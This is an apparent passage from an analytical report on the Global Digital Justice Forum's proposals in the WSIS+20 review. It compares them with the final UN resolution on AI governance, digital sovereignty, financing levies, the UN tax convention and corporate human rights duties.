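| Shared computing on the model of CERN (para 100) | Partnerships to increase access to computing power, open models and training data (para 85) |
| Copyright reform (para 97 and "fair learning") | None in the AI paragraphs |

The wording in paragraphs 13 and 70 is not evidence of the Forum's influence, because the Zero Draft already contained nearly all of it.

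The Forum also failed to get governments to state that digital public goods, such as open-source software and open AI models, should "do no harm". This was a much smaller request, and the Forum said it built on language from the Compact. The Forum and IT for Change raised it again on 8 December, but governments left it out of paragraph 17, where they required only that these goods comply with applicable laws, standards and best practices.

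### Help with skills and access

Most of what governments did agree on was practical support. In paragraph 85, they encouraged international partnerships to train people and increase access to AI resources. They also promised to use existing UN mechanisms to build high-performance computing skills in developing countries. This was the closest they came to a "CERN for AI", but they did not commit to a shared facility.

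In paragraph 86 of the final text, governments asked the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's existing training programmes and fill any gaps, including through research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. The United Nations Zero Draft had asked the Secretary-General to launch the fellowship so that officials from developing countries could participate meaningfully in global AI governance. The final text does not mention this purpose, and neither version provided new funding. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some governments considered these measures important, while others feared that they would duplicate existing work.

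Governments also dropped the Zero Draft's paragraph on AI's possible harm to jobs, the environment, human rights and the integrity of information, but they mentioned some of these effects elsewhere, such as job losses in paragraph 34.

### Digital sovereignty, with and without rights

The Forum proposed a new paragraph 97a, which would have recognised digital sovereignty and the right to development as "central to global AI Governance". The paragraph also supported the right of all countries to benefit from AI and to regulate it themselves. For this proposal, the Forum drew on and cited the 2025 statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Iran.

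The Global Digital Justice Forum gave a fuller reason for this in May 2026. It argued that powerful countries pressure developing countries into digital trade and cooperation agreements that do not suit their needs. A recognised right to regulate would give developing countries' negotiators something to cite.

The main objection is that repressive governments could cite it too, to reject criticism of how they use AI on their own people. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, lists unlawful surveillance and censorship among the risks in its statement on the UN's AI dialogue, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*.

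Paragraph 97a partly addressed this. Countries would have these rights "while upholding fundamental rights", and their regulations would protect "the fundamental rights of their citizens". This wording would make the paragraph harder to quote in defence of repression. But each government would decide for itself whether it met the condition, and the word "citizens" leaves out migrants and refugees. "Fundamental rights" is also vaguer than "international human rights law", the standard the Forum used in paragraph 97.

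Iran and Russia, both BRICS members, objected to the resolution's human rights language, which gives this worry some basis. Such governments could welcome the part of 97a on sovereignty and ignore the part on rights.

On 8 December, the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change asked for the paragraph again, now as 83a. Their one-sentence request kept digital sovereignty and the right to development but left out the clause on rights, which made it the version of 83a that was easiest to abuse. They may have left the clause out only to be brief, and in the same statement they asked governments to restore a Zero Draft paragraph on states' human rights obligations.

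They did not get what they asked for. Rev 4, the UN General Assembly draft of 13 December, does not mention digital sovereignty in its AI paragraphs, 84 to 87, which governments adopted almost word for word. The draft includes the right to development, but in paragraph 69, as part of a general commitment to human rights. In paragraph 17, governments recognised that each society will develop shared digital systems according to its own priorities. This is close to the Forum's idea of technological choice, but it concerns digital public infrastructure rather than AI regulation and was already in the Zero Draft.

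In 2026 the coalition began to describe sovereignty differently, writing in May that choices about innovation should rest on the sovereignty "of all nations and peoples". The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called in their *Joint Statement* (2026) for "development sovereignty" over cross-border data flows, together with collective privacy and the right of communities to decide how others use their data. This answers the objection better than the clause in 97a, because communities could also assert these rights against their own government. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The future of data governance for development* similarly proposes treating sovereignty as a claim to authority over "underlying interests", which makes it possible to ask whose interests a government is protecting.

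### An AI constitution in one sentence

In its speech to the General Assembly on 17 December, IT for Change (2025) called for an "international AI constitution" founded on democracy at the global level. It also wanted a new body, the Global Technology Assessment Mechanism, to govern every emerging technology. The speaker did not say what rights or duties the constitution would contain, whether it would be a treaty, or who would enforce it. Three minutes allowed little detail, but Bot Populi later repeated both proposals in nearly the same words without elaborating.

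The mechanism's role is also unclear, because assessing a technology (gathering evidence about its effects) is a different task from governing it (deciding what people may do with it). The UN was already setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum came closer to a workable design in May 2026, when it called for an independent mechanism for mandatory risk assessments before high-risk AI systems go into use and for audits afterwards. The Forum did not connect this mechanism to the December proposal or say who would run it.

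### The Global Dialogue in 2026

In October 2025 the Forum proposed a new paragraph 129a, under which the CSTD would have discussed the Compact's work on data and AI at every annual review of WSIS. The CSTD would also have followed up the recommendations of its data working group. It would then have dealt with data and AI together, which makes sense because AI systems depend on data. The working group makes the same connection in a draft of its report quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data.

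Governments gave the CSTD a smaller role than that. Under paragraphs 122 and 125 of the resolution, it considers a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact in 2026 and contributes to the Compact's review in 2027. It does not host the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new annual meeting. According to the Group of 77 (2026), El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, and UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union led its secretariat.

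The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Forum had asked for a consensus on binding standards, a precautionary approach and moratoria on high-risk AI, but the meeting resulted in a summary by the co-chairs. CADE lists unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the summary's recurring themes, but not precaution or moratoria. The co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power and for helping developing countries to develop and govern AI, not just use it. These calls are close to the Forum's argument for shared computing, though again without a facility or a fund.

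CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that IT for Change, APC and other Forum members had asked the UN to exclude "industry-backed actors" from the Scientific Panel. The Dialogue's programme scheduled the Panel's annual report for the first morning. In the read-out that the Global Network Initiative published on 31 July, the Forum and four other coalitions cited the Panel's doubts about whether existing liability rules can hold transnational companies accountable for harm from AI.

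The five coalitions asked the co-chairs to make precaution the baseline for AI and to name uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. They also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. Their recommendations on AI policy do not mention digital sovereignty. The Forum's proposed limits on AI thus had wider support in civil society than its language on sovereignty. Even the Global Digital Rights Coalition, which disagreed with the Forum on internet governance, supported the limits.

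The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Governments disagree even about the UN's role. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so many developing countries did not vote for the draft either.

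## Financing and corporate accountability

The Global Digital Justice Forum does not expect private investors to fund shared computing, cheap internet connections or public data systems in the countries with the least money for them. Companies build networks and data centres where enough customers can pay for them, and they tend not to invest where people are poor or live far apart, because the risk is higher and the return lower.

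Governments in those countries have little to spend instead. In its appeal to the review, *No digital justice without fiscal justice*, the Global Digital Justice Forum cites global public debt of $100 trillion. It also says that aid from the main donor countries is stuck at 0.37 per cent of their national income, about half the agreed target. It concludes that the companies that profit most from the internet have to provide the money.

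### Taxes and levies

The Forum's best-known proposal is a digital development tax. Companies that have benefited for decades from a free and open internet would help pay to connect people still offline. The Forum credits the idea to the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report "Our Common Agenda", which put the number of people offline at 3.8 billion. The Forum's own appeal puts it at 2.6 billion.

In its October 2025 comments, the Global Digital Justice Forum also asked governments to set up a Global Taskforce on Financing for Inclusive Digital Transformation. In the taskforce, governments and public finance experts would explore "solidarity levies", charges that would pay for digital, data and AI infrastructure in developing countries. The Forum modeled the proposal on the existing Global Solidarity Levies Task Force.

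The Forum also wants every country to have the right to tax digital services that foreign companies sell to its residents. Unlike a levy, this tax would let each country keep what it collected, but a poor country with few internet users would not collect much. A levy could bring it money from elsewhere, but governments would first have to agree on who collects the money and how to share it.

The Forum left those questions to the proposed taskforce and suggested no rate. IT for Change did not suggest one either when it asked the General Assembly on 17 December for "major transaction levies on technology companies". The voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund closed in 2009, which is an argument for making payment compulsory. But companies might pass a levy on to their customers, which would be awkward for the Forum, since it also wants governments to abolish taxes on social media and mobile money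 because they fall hardest on poor users.

### Where the loss figures come from

The appeal gives two estimates of what developing countries lose. Neither measures the tax that technology companies avoid.

The Forum cited an estimate that developing countries lost $56 billion in potential tariff revenue between 2017 and 2020, or about $14 billion a year. The least developed countries accounted for $8 billion of the total. The estimate came from a 2022 research paper by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, on the World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Under the moratorium, a country could not charge duty on a downloaded film as it could on an imported DVD. Actual revenue would depend on the duties each country chose and on how much people still bought once they applied.

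The second estimate is that illicit capital flight from developing countries amounts to ten times global aid and twice what these countries pay each year on their debts. The Forum links to slides on debt and development by a Professor Waris on the European Parliament's website. The estimate covers illicit flows in general, with no separate figure for digital companies.

On profit shifting, in which a company books its profits in low-tax countries, the Forum writes only of "monumental costs". Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page that the campaign group keeps updating, reports a newer estimate that comes closer to what the Forum needs. It is from a study the group published in August 2026 with Public Services International, a member of the Forum, and puts the extra tax that countries could collect by taxing multinationals where their real economic activity takes place at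 $500 billion a year. The estimate covers multinationals in every industry, and both organisations campaign for the change.

### Private and blended finance

Governments took a more favourable view of private money. In the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/173*, they recognised the "critical importance" of private investment (paragraph 64) and named blended finance as one way to make broadband affordable (paragraph 27). Blended finance uses public or donor money, such as guarantees or cheap loans, to attract private investors to a project.

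The growth of the internet gives this view some support. Governments noted that expanding markets had helped to raise investment enormously since the summit. Private investment, with some public help, has greatly extended networks. More than 93 per cent of the world's population now lives within reach of a 4G network, and internet use rose from just over 15 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. In low-income countries, however, only 23 per cent of people use the internet.

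Digital projects may also have untapped sources of private money. Participants in a session at the WSIS Forum (2026) considered pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds underused, as well as Africa's 11 multilateral financial institutions, whose balance sheets total about $70 billion.

IT for Change disputed the case for blended finance in its Bot Populi essay on the review. It cited the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing AI, which found that returns in countries just starting out with AI are often too low, given the risk, to attract enough private investment. Drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, IT for Change argued that blended finance in these countries reduces private investors' risk without directing their money to sectors that are public policy priorities.

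Blended finance exists to improve returns that are too low, so the UN finding does not settle the question. IT for Change has a stronger argument about control. If the public carries the risk, it should have a say in what gets built, but governments could secure that by attaching conditions to their money.

In its background paper for the review, APC, a member of the Forum, recommends blended finance alongside bonds, solidarity contributions, possible revenue from technology companies and reformed universal service funds, which finance networks in places the market neglects. It also wants public tracking of commitments and results. The coalition's members thus agree that companies should contribute more, but differ on how far to rely on private investors.

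### The internal task force

Governments created a task force on finance, but it differed from the one the Forum had proposed. Most of the change came after Rev 1, the UN General Assembly draft of 7 November.

| | Forum's proposal | Rev 1, para 64 | Resolution, para 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Governments | UN Secretary-General, invited to consider it | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), with other UN bodies |
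| Who takes part | Governments, experts in public finance and fiscal justice | All stakeholders, including multilateral lenders | Internal to the UN Group on the Information Society |
| Task | Explore solidarity levies | Consider future financial mechanisms | Assess gaps, recommend improvements, monitor commitments |
| Report | Not specified | To the General Assembly in 2026 | To the CSTD in 2027 |

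The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) coordinates the digital work of UN agencies. Its task force has no new budget and has to work "within existing resources".

Global Partners Digital, a human rights and digital policy organisation, described the result as a compromise. Members of the Group of 77 wanted new financial mechanisms, the United States opposed them, and the European Union and others preferred to make better use of existing ones. The Forum was therefore on the side of many developing countries, but they could not persuade the United States.

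Rev 4 already included the change on 13 December. Two days later, the Forum, IT for Change and APC held an event on finance in New York with the UN Development Programme and Co-Develop. IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026) records that a speaker on South Africa's experience still supported a task force "working with all stakeholder[s]".

Participants at the WSIS Forum in July 2026 were still offering advice to the task force "as it starts its work". By early December UNGIS had named 29 members from 24 organisations on the task force's web page, but had posted no findings there. The members come from UN bodies and from the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. No government, company or civil society group has a seat. One member, Mehdi Snene, led the research for the UN report on AI finance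 that IT for Change cites.

Paragraph 67 does not mention taxes or levies, but nothing in it prevents the task force from recommending them. Governments would then have to decide whether to act.

### The UN tax talks

The Forum's demand for a right to tax digital services has better prospects in another UN process, the negotiations on a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation and a separate protocol on cross-border services. Under most existing tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office. An online platform can earn money from millions of users in a country without such a presence.

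A draft of the protocol came out on 20 July 2026. According to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), the draft would allow the country where the income arises to tax fees for services, automated digital services and insurance premiums. The draft left the tax rates open.

Governments discussed the protocol in New York in August. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that they appeared to agree that it should cover digital services taxes, which income tax treaties usually do not. A treaty can also restrict the taxes it covers, so this is not yet a victory for the Forum.

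The main dispute is whether to tax revenue or profit. If a platform earns $100 in a country and spends $90 to provide the service, a gross tax applies to the whole $100, while a net tax applies only to the $10 of profit. A gross tax is easier for a small tax office to collect, but a company might owe it even when it makes a loss. Many OECD countries consider gross taxation unacceptable. Switzerland and France also found the draft's net version, based on "a reasonable allocation of profits", unworkable, and Kenya thought companies could abuse it.

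Negotiators aim for consensus on the protocols but can decide by majority. Some European delegates therefore asked to choose which provisions would apply to which of their existing treaties. That could leave gaps in the convention, and the Forum wants "no carve-outs for the digital economy".

Business groups also oppose parts of the plan. The International Chamber of Commerce published a report projecting that a UN tax proposal would harm developing countries. The Tax Justice Network called the report's claims "deeply flawed". The network also criticised a separate OECD deal that exempts US multinationals, including the largest American technology companies, from parts of the global minimum tax.

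The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to last two weeks. The latest draft of the convention no longer defines illicit financial flows, and the Tax Justice Network fears this will let tax avoidance escape the rules. Negotiators have to present the final convention and both early protocols to the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

### Duties for companies

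On corporate conduct, the Forum started from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies should carry out due diligence by finding out how their business might harm people, acting to prevent that harm and reporting what they have done. The principles are not a treaty, so companies are legally bound to follow them only where national law requires the same conduct.

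In October 2025 the Forum wanted governments to call on companies to comply with their "mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence obligations". This wording treats due diligence as binding, though it is only expected under the principles, and extends it to the environment. The Forum's reason was that urging companies to respect the principles had not worked. The Forum may be right, but a General Assembly resolution cannot bind companies either, so states would have to pass laws or agree on a treaty to make due diligence mandatory.

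The Forum also wanted states to be accountable for what their digital companies do abroad. Under the Guiding Principles, states should make clear that companies based on their territory should respect human rights everywhere, but are not required to regulate what those companies do abroad. The Forum acknowledged this gap in the law, but it made its demand for accountability only in its explanations and proposed no wording for governments to adopt.

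The Forum's most provocative proposal was to condemn "the participation of transnational digital corporations in the economy of genocide". The Guiding Principles set standards of conduct and contain no such condemnation. The phrase "economy of genocide" also appears in the title of a 2025 report by Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. The Forum named no conflict or company, so governments would have had to agree on whom they were condemning.

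A month later, at a consultation on Rev 1, IT for Change (2025) used more careful wording, referring to companies whose actions "may contribute to or enable" grave violations. In their joint statement of 8 December, the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change did not mention genocide or due diligence.

In paragraph 71 of the resolution, as in Rev 1, governments called on the private sector only to "apply" the principles. They added two references to the principles, one addressed to surveillance companies (paragraph 74) and one that also names social media companies (paragraph 76). The Forum had asked for something similar, but it also wanted social media companies to examine how their ranking systems spread disinformation and hate speech. Governments left out that request and a duty of care for platforms.

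### Labour, waste, data centres and market power

Rev 1 said that new technologies should complement human labour, "safeguarding employment rights and welfare". Rev 2 omitted that phrase, and on 8 December the Forum asked for it to be restored. Governments did not restore it in paragraph 34. They also left out the Forum's October additions on exploitation in AI supply chains, surveillance at work and basic guarantees for platform workers.

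Rev 1 dropped the paragraph on electronic waste. IT for Change objected on 14 November, and Rev 2 included one again, but without the reference to the Basel Convention, a treaty that controls the movement of hazardous waste between countries. The coalition asked for the reference again in December, without success. The treaty still binds the countries that have joined it, so the omission is mainly a missed chance to press for compliance.

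The resolution met only some of the Forum's demands on data centres. The Forum wanted governments to recognise data centres' water use as well as their energy use. Rev 1 mentioned only energy, but in paragraph 43 of the resolution governments expressed concern about both. They did not require impact assessments or public consultation before construction, though the Forum had called for this during the review. In October it wrote of consulting local communities, with particular attention to Indigenous and tribal groups. In November IT for Change went further and asked for their "free, prior and informed consent", which would let a community refuse a data centre.

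Governments kept a sentence on market concentration throughout the negotiations. In paragraph 31 they recognised that including everyone fairly will take "efforts to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The Forum had wanted the words "global governance efforts", but governments did not add them, so nobody is made responsible for tackling the problem. The coalition complained about this gap in December, but the remedy it proposed, a paragraph on digital sovereignty in AI, would not have required anyone to act against monopolies either.

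### Three verdicts on the outcome

IT for Change's Bot Populi essay identified three major omissions: a precautionary approach, concrete methods to limit corporate power, and a financing proposal with "teeth". It called for a dedicated dialogue among governments about the companies that control data and AI supply chains, covering workers' rights, the environment and tax. It also proposed a global public fund to which rich countries and large technology companies would contribute most, as reparations for "digital colonialism". It dismissed the task force as an attempt "to find out what we already know".

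The essay concedes that a weakened UN may be unable to agree on strong rules at present. It proposes building a movement outside the UN and supporting small, decentralised technology projects led from the South. It does not describe anything in the resolution as a gain, including the permanent mandate of the Internet Governance Forum.

APC was much more positive than IT for Change, although the two had campaigned together throughout. It welcomed the permanent mandate, the broader treatment of human rights, the support for community networks and the instruction that every Action Line should address gender equality. It also welcomed the task force, but regretted that it would not include all stakeholders or explicitly involve governments and financial institutions. The World Bank was later included, which meets part of that objection.

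Global Partners Digital also saw a good result in difficult circumstances. It valued the commitment to human rights and shared governance when security and sovereignty increasingly dominate digital policy, and it expected the new road maps and targets to help implement the resolution. It shared some of IT for Change's regrets. It wanted a clearer signal against technologies that are incompatible with human rights law, and warned that the UN human rights office had received a role but no additional resources.

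The organisations judged the outcome differently largely because they wanted different things. A permanent Internet Governance Forum is a success for a group that wanted to protect open discussion, but it does not send money to poor countries or impose duties on companies. On finance, where their different aims matter less, all three found the outcome inadequate.
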